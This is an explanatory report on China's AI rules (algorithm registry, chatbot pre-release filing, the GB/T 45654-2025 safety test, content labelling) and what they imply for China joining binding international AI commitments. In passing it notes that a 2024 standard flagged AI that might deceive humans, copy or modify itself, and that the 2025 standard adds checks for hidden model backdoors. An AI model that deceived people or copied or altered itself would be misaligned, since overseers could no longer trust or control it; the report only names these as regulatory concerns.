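# China's domestic AI regulations as groundwork for binding international commitments

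## What the question is and how China makes AI rules and treaties

China brought four sets of binding AI rules into force between March 2022 and September 2025. They cover the algorithms that choose what users see online, synthetic media such as deepfakes, public chatbots, and the labelling of AI-generated content. Sheehan (2024) describes China as the first country to introduce detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI, in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

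Governments have meanwhile begun to consider making binding commitments to one another on AI. A binding international commitment is an obligation that a state accepts under international law, normally by treaty. Declarations, joint statements and voluntary pledges do not count. The question here is whether China's domestic rules make it more ready to accept such a commitment, or whether they mostly control what people in China read and do not address the dangers of the most capable models.

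### Authority, ability and will

"Readiness" can mean at least three things, and arguments about China often switch between them. Suppose a treaty obliged each party to stop its companies from releasing any model that failed an agreed safety test. First, a Chinese body would need legal authority to order a company to hold a model back. Second, China would need the administrative ability to identify which companies are training such models, run the test, and find out whether a company has ignored the order. Third, China's leaders would need the political will to accept the limit, which probably depends on what the United States accepts and what the limit would cost Chinese industry.

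A state can have authority, ability or will without the other two. It can ban by law something it cannot detect, or employ capable inspectors who lack a mandate. It can also have the law and the inspectors but refuse to sign a treaty because it expects its rivals to cheat. Domestic rules are good evidence about authority and fairly good evidence about ability, but it is much less clear how much they reveal about will.

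### Content control and frontier safety

Content control is regulation of what an AI system says or shows, especially on political subjects and public order. For example, Sheehan cites a requirement in the recommendation rules that platforms manually intervene in lists of top searches and hot topics so that the promoted items fit "mainstream value orientations". Frontier safety covers measures against severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks, or humans losing control of the system. A frontier safety rule might require a developer to test whether its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and to withhold the model if it could.

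Safety regulation and censorship may both require a developer to submit a model for testing before release, though the testers look for different things. People can therefore read the same Chinese rules as a foundation for safety regulation or as plain censorship.

The origins of the rules are fairly clear. Sheehan traces the recommendation rules to the Communist Party's alarm, around 2017, at the news app Toutiao, whose algorithm weakened the Party's control over which stories reached readers. He traces the synthetic media rules to face-swap videos. In 2020, a magazine article about food delivery riders, whose routes and delivery times were set by an algorithm, caused a public outcry, and the recommendation rules came to include protections for such workers, along with limits on price discrimination. Those provisions are neither content control nor frontier safety, so the rules cover more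 than those two categories.

The Chinese word *anquan* is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security", as *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) notes about the "security self-assessment" that the rules require of some providers. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may concern forbidden speech, hacking or AI systems escaping human control, and readers can tell which only from the detailed provisions.

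### The ranks of Chinese rules

Chinese legal instruments form a hierarchy, and a rule's place in it limits what the rule can do. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out this hierarchy. The law dates from 2000 and took its present form in March 2023.

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws, which rank below the constitution. The full Congress meets once a year, so the smaller Standing Committee does most of the legislating. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and similar bodies issue departmental rules, which rank below administrative regulations. A departmental rule may only carry out a law or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Without such a basis, it cannot add to anyone's duties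 or take away rights. The only penalties it can create on its own are warnings, public criticism, and fines below a ceiling set by the State Council.

National standards are technical documents outside this ladder. Only mandatory standards are legally binding, but a regulator can give a recommended standard force in practice by testing companies against it. Other documents are not binding at all. The best known in this field is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and responses first published in 2024 and revised in 2025 and 2026.

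The rules on recommendation algorithms, on deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter media) and on generative AI services are all departmental rules. The labelling measures rank slightly lower because the CAC and three other bodies circulated them by notice instead of by formal order, which makes them a "normative document" in Chinese legal terms. None of these four sets of rules has the rank of a law or a State Council regulation. A mandatory national standard sets out the technical form of the labels.

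China's higher-ranking laws and regulations contain few provisions on AI. CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reported a plan to add AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring but puts no specific duty on developers. In July 2026, the CAC published a revised draft of the Measures for Internet Information Services, a State Council regulation from 2000. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the draft has 94 articles, with a new section on "intelligent information services" that covers labelling, recommendation algorithms and the response to larger AI safety risks. If the State Council adopts the draft, some matters now governed by departmental rules will be covered by a higher-ranking regulation.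 China does not yet have a general AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November.

The CAC's rules draw their legal authority from statutes on networks, data and personal information. It is debatable whether those statutes would support a duty to test whether models can help with weapons, or a power to stop a training run. If they would not, the CAC could not create that duty or power through another departmental rule, and the State Council or the legislature would have to act for China to carry out a treaty on the subject.

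### Who makes the rules, and when they made them

The CAC leads AI rulemaking. It is both a state regulator and the office of the Party commission on cyberspace, so it has political standing that an ordinary ministry lacks. Sheehan records that it published the drafts of both the recommendation and the deep synthesis rules alone, and that other ministries joined it in signing the final texts.

Article 4 of the same July 2026 draft, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released for comment in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), divides responsibilities among government bodies. The CAC coordinates cybersecurity nationwide and enforces the rules on online content. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as the telecommunications regulator, oversees market entry, network resources and the running of the industry. The police handle public order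 online and cybercrime, and the state security organs handle offences against national security.

This arrangement suits internet services better than frontier models. Sheehan suggested in 2023 that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, its core competence, and that the science ministry could gain influence.

The planning commission (formally the National Development and Reform Commission) is mainly an economic body, but it co-signed the generative AI rules and speaks for the government on AI legislation. On 3 November 2026, one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, called for countries to work together on safety standards, vulnerability notices and risk warnings, as Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reported. Wang described AI safety as a problem that no company, industry or country could solve alone.

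TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the technical standards behind the rules and also wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework. The market regulator has a broader standards role, which includes international work. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports the regulator's count of 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities. These numbers show that China is comfortable with international technical work, but they are little evidence of how it approaches treaties, since adopting an international standard is normally voluntary.

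The table gives the dates of the four sets of rules. "Issued" is the date on the final text.

| Rules on | Draft | Issued | In force | Issuing bodies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC; industry and public security ministries; market regulator |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC; industry and public security ministries |
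| Generative AI services | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC and six others, among them the planning commission and the industry ministry |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | CAC; industry and public security ministries; broadcasting regulator |

The generative AI rules went from draft to taking effect in about four months, whereas a national law usually takes years. Consultation still had some effect, because the final text was, in Sheehan's judgement, significantly less restrictive than the April draft. The timing of rules could also go wrong, as when regulators finished the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

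### How China concludes a treaty

China makes treaties through a separate process with different people in charge, under the NPC Standing Committee's 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*). For a treaty in the name of the state or the government, the foreign ministry, or another ministry working with it, recommends negotiation and drafts a Chinese text. The State Council examines the draft and decides. If negotiations then change the text substantially, it goes back to the State Council. The premier or the foreign minister signs the negotiators' authorization, called full powers.

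What happens after signature depends on the kind of agreement. The Standing Committee must decide on the ratification of six kinds:

- political treaties, such as treaties of friendship or peace
- treaties on territory and boundaries
- treaties on extradition and judicial assistance
- treaties that differ from Chinese law
- treaties whose parties have agreed that ratification is necessary
- any others that require ratification

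The State Council submits the treaty, the Standing Committee votes, and the president ratifies it in accordance with the vote. For a multilateral treaty, the foreign ministry then deposits the instrument of ratification with the state or organisation that keeps the treaty. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval or are simply filed for the record.

A single department may also conclude an agreement within its own remit. The CAC could in principle sign one with a foreign counterpart on the format of AI labels, for example, and would have to go to the State Council only if the subject were of major importance or touched another ministry's field. A serious treaty on frontier models would almost certainly go through the full process, if only because its parties would probably insist on ratification. A joint statement that does not amount to a treaty needs none of these steps.

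Regulations that the State Council issued in 2022 require officials to report treaties involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to a summary on the government website gov.cn. The Party leadership has therefore already considered such a treaty by the time it reaches the Standing Committee.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, is a recent example. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement for the government on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Standing Committee ratified it 113 days later, on 6 November, at a sitting that also passed laws on corruption and Antarctica, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days after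 that, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that 38 countries had become founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). The procedure can therefore be quick when the leadership wants an agreement. However, Guo described the organisation's work as practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, which is a smaller commitment than a limit on China's own developers.

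Ratifying a treaty binds China towards the other parties but does not by itself settle what a Chinese company must do. The constitution has no general clause that turns treaties into domestic law, and the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 only partly fills that gap. *关于对外关系法草案合宪性涉宪性问题的研究意见* (2024), from the legislature's Constitution Office, describes the law as the first statute to make clear how treaties relate to the constitution, by providing that they must not conflict with it. The law also commits the state to perform its treaties in good faith and take "appropriate measures" to implement them, but implementation must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest.

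In practice, treaties take effect in Chinese domestic law in two ways. Some statutes, such as the Civil Procedure Law, contain a clause that gives a treaty priority where the treaty and the statute differ. Elsewhere, the state has to write the obligation into a domestic law, regulation or rule. None of the four sets of AI rules has a priority clause, so China would have to write a treaty duty on AI developers into its own rules, through the hierarchy of instruments and the regulators described above.

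There are four competing answers to the question. One is that China's early, centralised rules have already given it the filing systems, reviewers and habits of compliance that an international commitment would need. Critics reply that these rules control content and barely touch frontier risks, which are what other governments would most want a treaty to cover. Others think that gap is closing, because Chinese regulators and standards writers are extending the rules to severe harms from the most capable models. A fourth view is that domestic regulation has rather little effect on whether China joins a treaty, and that its leaders sign or refuse according to their diplomatic interests.

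## How algorithm filing and pre-release review of chatbots work

China's rules on recommendation algorithms and chatbots use two separate filing systems. In the older one, the algorithm registry, which the CAC opened in March 2022, companies describe certain algorithms and submit a security self-assessment. The newer one, generative AI filing, is a more extensive procedure that a public chatbot goes through before release, and regulators test the model themselves. Chinese officials call both *beian*, an old administrative term for putting something on record with an authority, which is less than asking permission. Observers disagree about whether the chatbot procedure is really a filing or a request for permission.

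### The algorithm registry

The 2022 recommendation rules cover algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, search and filter, or schedule work and deliveries. Anyone who uses one to provide online information in mainland China must follow the rules, but only providers whose services have "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" must file. The rules do not define either phrase. A 2018 rule on security assessments lists forums, chat groups, short video and live streaming, along with any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could move people to act. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), the test in practice covers every public-facing AI service, including those developed abroad.

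Under Article 24, a provider that meets the test must file within ten working days of starting the service. It must report any later change within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, suggests that the drafters had a simple registration in mind, since the filing deadline falls after launch. Article 27 separately requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment.

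The filing has three parts. The first consists of the company's business licence, the identities of its legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm, and a signed letter of commitment. The second describes the algorithm, including its data sources, architecture, logic and risk controls, and contains a security self-assessment. The third explains where users encounter the algorithm in the product, how many use it each month, whether they can turn personalisation off, and how it protects minors.

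The CAC provides seven self-assessment templates for different kinds of algorithm. A company that recommends or ranks content must describe how it keeps that content diverse. A company that schedules deliveries must explain how it evaluates the algorithm's decisions, and a generative AI provider must cover the security of its model and data.

The CAC publishes only the algorithm's name and category, the company, the application, its main purpose and a filing number. It releases these in batches as Word documents, so anyone who wants to search the registry must first compile it, as Pi and colleagues did. A foreign government could learn from the published entries which companies had filed and what their algorithms were for, but not how any system had scored on a test.

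Users benefit more from the other rules than from the registry. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, lists the main duties. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must explain the basic logic behind them. They may not use a customer's preferences or buying habits to charge unreasonably different prices. They must offer a mode for minors that limits content and time, and adapt their services for older people. Under Article 20, platforms that assign jobs must protect workers' pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that set orders, pay, working hours and penalties. These duties apply to all providers, including those that do not have to file.

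### What the generative AI measures require

Article 2 of the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services applies the measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A company can therefore train a model of any size for its own use, or sell only to customers abroad, without filing under the measures. Critics who think the rules miss frontier risks emphasize this exemption.

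Article 4 sets out five principles. Services must uphold "core socialist values", which includes not producing content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They must prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and fair competition, respect other people's rights, and become more transparent, accurate and reliable. The security standard that regulators use to judge chatbots sorts risks into five classes, one for each principle.

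Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The April 2023 draft would have required them to guarantee those qualities, which no company training on web text could realistically do. Article 8 requires providers to write clear rules for the annotators who label training examples, train these annotators, and spot-check their work.

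Article 9 gives the provider the legal responsibilities of an online content producer, so a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and spreading it, delete it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report to the authorities. Article 12 requires labels on synthetic images and video.

Article 17 takes its filing duty almost entirely from the 2022 recommendation rules. A generative AI service that meets the public opinion or social mobilisation test must carry out a security assessment and file under the procedure in those rules, so on paper a chatbot faces the same filing as a news feed.

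Article 19 allows regulators to inspect services that fall within the scope of Article 2. On request, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithm works, and must give officials technical help.

### How the review works in practice

Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing. They described two parallel systems. A company usually starts with the algorithm registry, which is largely a formality. If its product is a generative AI service for the public, it must then go through the much harder generative AI filing.

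For this second filing, the company submits its internal test results and other documents to the provincial office of the CAC. It also creates test accounts so that officials can question the model before its public release. Some of the lawyers said the CAC gives this testing to outside agencies, but none named them. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The central CAC later publishes a national list of the services that have completed filing.

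The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward documents to Beijing, and about whether the company starts the process or waits for the CAC to ask. The CAC has not published what it tests, though everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content security to come first.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until satisfied with a model's safety and security. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who observed that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. The interviews favour Sheehan's reading, since officials get access before release and can keep a product offline. But the interviews are a small sample from one spring, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing.

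Pi and colleagues also describe the system as approval before market entry. They point out that the consultations and testing have no explicit legal basis, because the published procedure is an online form. The CAC has therefore built its strongest tool through practice, ahead of the written rules. A company could perhaps object that no rule requires it to hand over test accounts before launch, but it has little reason to try if it wants to do business in China.

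One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering sorting models by risk. Applications that call a model which has already completed filing, through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or in some other way, now only have to register with the provincial office. Businesses can still overlook this duty. 朱 and 吕 (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗？*, a law firm's article on filing and enforcement, say that companies adding a large model to customer service or marketing often give too little thought to whether they can launch immediately.

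### The security standard

The test used in the review has had two versions. The first was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. A national standard followed, GB/T 45654-2025, published by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction states that it supports filing, registration and testing, and Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for chatbots. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it along with other organisations, so some of the companies under review helped write the test.

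The standard lists 31 risks in five classes:

- content that violates core socialist values (8 risks), from incitement to subvert state power to terrorism, pornography and harmful false information
- discrimination (9 risks), for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health
- commercial violations (5 risks), such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights (7 risks), such as privacy, reputation or physical and mental health
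- failure to meet the needs of sensitive services (2 risks), meaning grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medical information

Companies then build three banks of test questions. The main bank covers all 31 risks and must have at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two classes and 20 for each of the others. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The third has at least 500 that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs" as well as gender, age and health. Without the third bank, a company could pass by training its chatbot to refuse all political questions. Companies must update all three banks at least once a month.

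To pass, a model must give answers free of all 31 risks to at least 90% of a sample of questions from the main bank. The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's output before any other processing, so a company cannot reach 90% by adding a keyword filter. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The 90% pass mark applies to the average over all the risks. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a question bank concern one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 on that risk. A model could get every one of these wrong and still pass comfortably. Averaging is reasonable for offensive speech, but much less so for a danger where a single bad answer could do great harm.

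The 2025 version keeps the 2024 thresholds but changes some of the surrounding text. The 2024 version, TC260-003, directed providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test to this passage, and the main text of the 2025 standard omits it. The main text also drops the requirement that a provider using another company's foundation model choose one that has been through filing. The new version adds checks for hidden backdoors in models and rules for models that run on phones and other devices.

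CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated both documents, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

### An example: taking a chatbot through filing

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own text model and wants to release it as a public Chinese-language chatbot. The company and its scores are invented, but the thresholds come from GB/T 45654-2025.

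The company first samples each data source for "illegal and unhealthy" information, and must exclude the source if such information makes up more than 5% of the sample. It then collects and filters data from the remaining sources. Staff read 4,000 random items from the filtered data, at least 96% of which must be clean. Software also scans at least 10% of the whole corpus, and at least 98% of the scanned items must be clean.

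Next, the company builds the question banks. The main bank has 2,000 questions and must include at least 50 on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of 14 others. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can divide the other 870 as it likes. It then runs the tests.

| Check | Sample | Required | First run | Final run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, read by staff | 4,000 items | at least 96% clean | 97% | 97% |
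| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of corpus | at least 98% clean | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Answers, judged by staff | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean | 93% | 93.4% |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | at least 285 refused | 291 | 288 |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | at most 15 refused | 27 | 13 |

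The first run fails on the last line because the model has learned to avoid ordinary questions about Chinese history. The engineers retrain it to answer more freely. In the second run, it refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but it also refuses only 283 of those it should refuse, two short of the threshold. The third run meets every threshold.

The company enters the service in the algorithm registry and submits the generative AI filing to the Zhejiang office of the CAC. The filing includes the company's self-assessment report, user agreement, annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Under TC260-003, at least three people had to sign an in-house assessment: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. A company could also mark a provision as not met and explain why, so a missed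 threshold did not automatically end the application, and the regulator made the decision.

Officials log in with the test accounts and ask their own questions. If they object to some of the answers about political leaders, for example, the company retrains the model, adds keywords and invites them to test again. In Beijing, the average filing took two months by February 2026, after the city introduced one-to-one guidance for companies, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

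After approval, the company must show the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page. It must also repeat its internal assessment after any important update and keep enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. If it had built the chatbot on another company's filed model, it could have registered with the Zhejiang office instead.

### Filing numbers and penalties

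By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, and provincial offices had registered another 955 applications or features built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The system also covers foreign companies' products, such as Apple's generative AI service, which completed filing for iPads and laptops in November, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

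The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government knows how many applicants gave up. A lawyer told Bit Wise that failing is hardly possible, since a company that does not pass can adjust its model and try again, though some may keep retrying for a long time. In May 2024, the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China and estimated that about 45% had completed filing. Sixty of the models came from academic institutions that may never have meant to release them.

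The fines in the rules are small. Under the recommendation rules, regulators can warn a provider that fails to file and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The generative AI measures set no fines and instead refer to the penalties in statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where no statute applies, regulators can warn a provider and eventually suspend the service.

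Losing access to the market matters much more to a company. Pi and colleagues write that a company that doesn't file can have its launch blocked or its product removed, and in extreme cases can face criminal liability. Some app stores ask for a filing number before they list an app. Local governments also reward filing, and Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

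The CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2026, and failure to file was among its first targets. By early July, regulators had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total also includes products with weak content filters or missing labels, and Xinhua did not give a separate figure for failure to file. Huawei added a check on filing and labelling to its app store. MiniMax reported blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software, a recognised security risk.

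The campaign's second phase dealt mainly with content. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported action against more than 2,400 websites and apps by early September. The published cases included fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities, vulgar remakes of classic novels and AI agents that produced obscene material. Services that refused to correct violations faced warnings, fines, removal or closure. Although the figures come from the regulator itself, they are fairly good evidence that the CAC can act against public apps in large numbers. They are little evidence that it could find a developer that trains a powerful model without releasing it.

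### How China's registry compares with Britain's

Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese system with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a British register in which government bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. They studied 17 Chinese and 9 British documents, including laws, guidance and submission templates, and coded them for aims, legal basis, scope, required information, and publication and updating. They then analysed the public entries in both registers.

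China's algorithm registry had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. About 87% of the entries concerned generative AI, either as services for users or as technology supplied to other companies. Most organisations (76%) had registered a single algorithm, while Tencent had 33, ByteDance 23 and Baidu 19. DeepSeek had two, the first of which appeared in June 2024, seven months before the release that made the company famous. The registry can therefore give early notice of a developer that later becomes important.

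The British register is much smaller, with about 80 records by 2025. Central government departments have had to use it since February 2024, but no regulator reviews the entries, and a department can deploy a tool without an entry. The register has far more public information about each tool, and anyone can search it, but the information can go out of date. The entry for a police tool that predicts domestic abuse lists 46 risk factors and includes a commitment to assess the tool's impact before deployment. By 2025 the police had not added the assessment, and the fact that they had put the tool on hold appeared only in other sources.

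One study concludes that registers can do more than provide transparency. China's register controls access to the market, helps officials follow the industry, and gives them a structure to which they can add duties. The CAC extended it from recommendation algorithms to synthetic media and then to chatbots, and later added labelling requirements, without building a new system each time. This finding is the most relevant to treaty readiness because it shows that the CAC can impose new obligations through an existing procedure.

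The comparison is limited because one register covers private companies and the other government departments, so some of the differences come from their different purposes. The study also relies on public documents, without direct observation of how Chinese officials check the technical material they receive. It expresses doubt that the authorities can verify all of it.

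## How the deep synthesis and labelling rules work

Regulators use filing to examine a company's system before the public can use it. The rules on synthetic media and labelling apply afterwards, to each picture, clip or passage of text that the system produces. They bind the company, its users and the platforms that spread the output.

*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, traces the duty to label to 2019, when the CAC and two other bodies required "prominent" labels on inauthentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality. The recommendation rules then required platforms to add any missing label before distributing synthetic content. The deep synthesis rules extended labelling to text, images and virtual scenes in January 2023, and the labelling measures of September 2025 cover anything made with AI.

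### Duties under the deep synthesis rules

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) define "deep synthesis" to include question-and-answer dialogue as well as deepfakes, so the rules already covered chatbots when they took effect.

Most of the duties fall on providers, the companies that offer a service to users. They must verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish through the service. They must review users' inputs and the service's outputs, keep logs, and maintain a library of features for recognising illegal content. If someone uses the service to spread false information, the provider must correct it publicly and report it to the CAC. App stores must check a provider's filing and security assessment.

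Technical supporters, the companies that supply the underlying model or tool, must also enter the algorithm registry. They must assess the security of any tool that generates or edits faces or voices, or that depicts things related to national security or the nation's image. A company can be both a technical supporter and a service provider. DeepSeek, for example, supplies models to other services and runs its own chatbot. Users may not produce fake news or remove labels.

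A provider that offers face or voice editing must prompt the user to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and to obtain that person's separate consent. The rule does not require the provider to check that the user did this, so a tick box might satisfy it.

Providers must attach a technical mark to everything their service generates or edits, and add a conspicuous label where the content could confuse or mislead the public. The rules list chat and writing tools that imitate people, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic virtual scenes, and other services that generate or significantly alter content. They did not specify how large a label should be or what the technical mark should contain, so companies had to work that out for themselves for more than two years.

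### Where the labels go and what they contain

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, supplied the missing detail. They distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in the file's metadata for machines to read. The table gives the standard's requirements for explicit labels, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

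| Medium | Form of the label | Position | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Words such as "AI-generated", or a superscript "AI" | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Clear font and colour |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Characters 5% of the shortest side in height |
| Audio | Spoken words, or the rhythm short-long-short-short | Beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
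| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame, optionally again later | 5% of the shortest side; 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame, optionally again later | 5% of the shortest side |

The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI". A chatbot can instead keep a notice on screen, beside its answers or at the top or bottom of the window.

The implicit label is a short string of text in a metadata field whose name includes "AIGC", for AI-generated content. It records whether the content is confirmed (1), possible (2) or suspected (3) AI output. It also holds the name or code of the service that made the content and of the platform distributing it, along with the unique number each gave the item. Two optional fields can hold a digital signature or other protection against tampering.

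The standard permits but does not require invisible watermarks, which are hidden in the pixels or sound. Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, explained this choice in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Watermarks are more robust, but many small and medium-sized platforms could not have handled them, so the regulators chose a weaker mark that nearly every company could apply.

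### One video from the app to the platform

In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a bed and breakfast in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated clip of his "new Maybach". Old friends called to ask for loans, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). Nothing on the screen showed that the car wasn't real. Suppose he had made the clip a month or two later with a Chinese app, as a vertical 1,080 by 1,920 pixel video.

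Wang signs in with a verified phone number, and the app screens his prompt and the finished clip for prohibited content. The app displays "AI-generated" in a corner of the picture for at least the first two seconds, in characters at least 54 pixels high. It also writes the value 1, its name and a number for the clip into the metadata. No platform has carried the video yet, so the app repeats its name and the clip's number in the distributor's fields. The file Wang downloads must include the visible label.

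He then uploads the clip to a video platform, where he is supposed to declare that AI made it. Whether or not he does, the platform reads the metadata, finds the 1, and displays a notice beside the video. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, announced such a check for undeclared videos when the rules took effect. The platform also writes its own name and number into the distributor's fields. If a second platform later carries the clip, its details replace those of the first, because the regulators wanted to save companies the cost of storing the whole chain. An investigator could learn who made the clip and who carried it last, but not which platforms carried it in between.

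If Wang films his screen and uploads the recording, it lacks the original clip's metadata. If he declares that the clip is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be and writes a 2 in the file's metadata. If he doesn't declare it but the platform detects the visible label or other traces of generation, it marks the clip as suspected AI output and writes a 3. If it detects neither, it adds no label.

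Wang can also ask the app for a copy without the visible label. The app may provide one if its user agreement makes his own labelling duties clear, and it must keep logs for at least six months. OCPL notes that even this copy must contain the metadata.

The metadata does not include his name, but the company can use the clip's number to find his account in the app's logs, and that account is tied to a verified identity. Officials can therefore ask the company who made a clip.

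### What is known about compliance

According to national figures in Yu's February 2026 article, Doubao, DeepSeek and other major generators labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, and platforms added notices to more than 220 million. On the first anniversary, Beijing's regulator reported that 597 billion items had been labelled at generation and more than 800 million in distribution, and that 68 large companies in the city were using both kinds of label (MLex, *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels*, 2026).

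These numbers show that large companies set up labelling systems quickly. They can't be used to calculate compliance rates because nobody has published how many items lacked a required label. The first count in each pair is roughly 700 times the second, probably because it includes chatbot answers that nobody posted. A survey by the TC260 secretariat found that, one month in, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels helped them recognise AI content.

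Regulators have also punished failures to label AI content. In a February campaign, they penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items (TechNode, 2026). Many of the items were fabricated stories or impersonations, so the missing label was often not the only offence.

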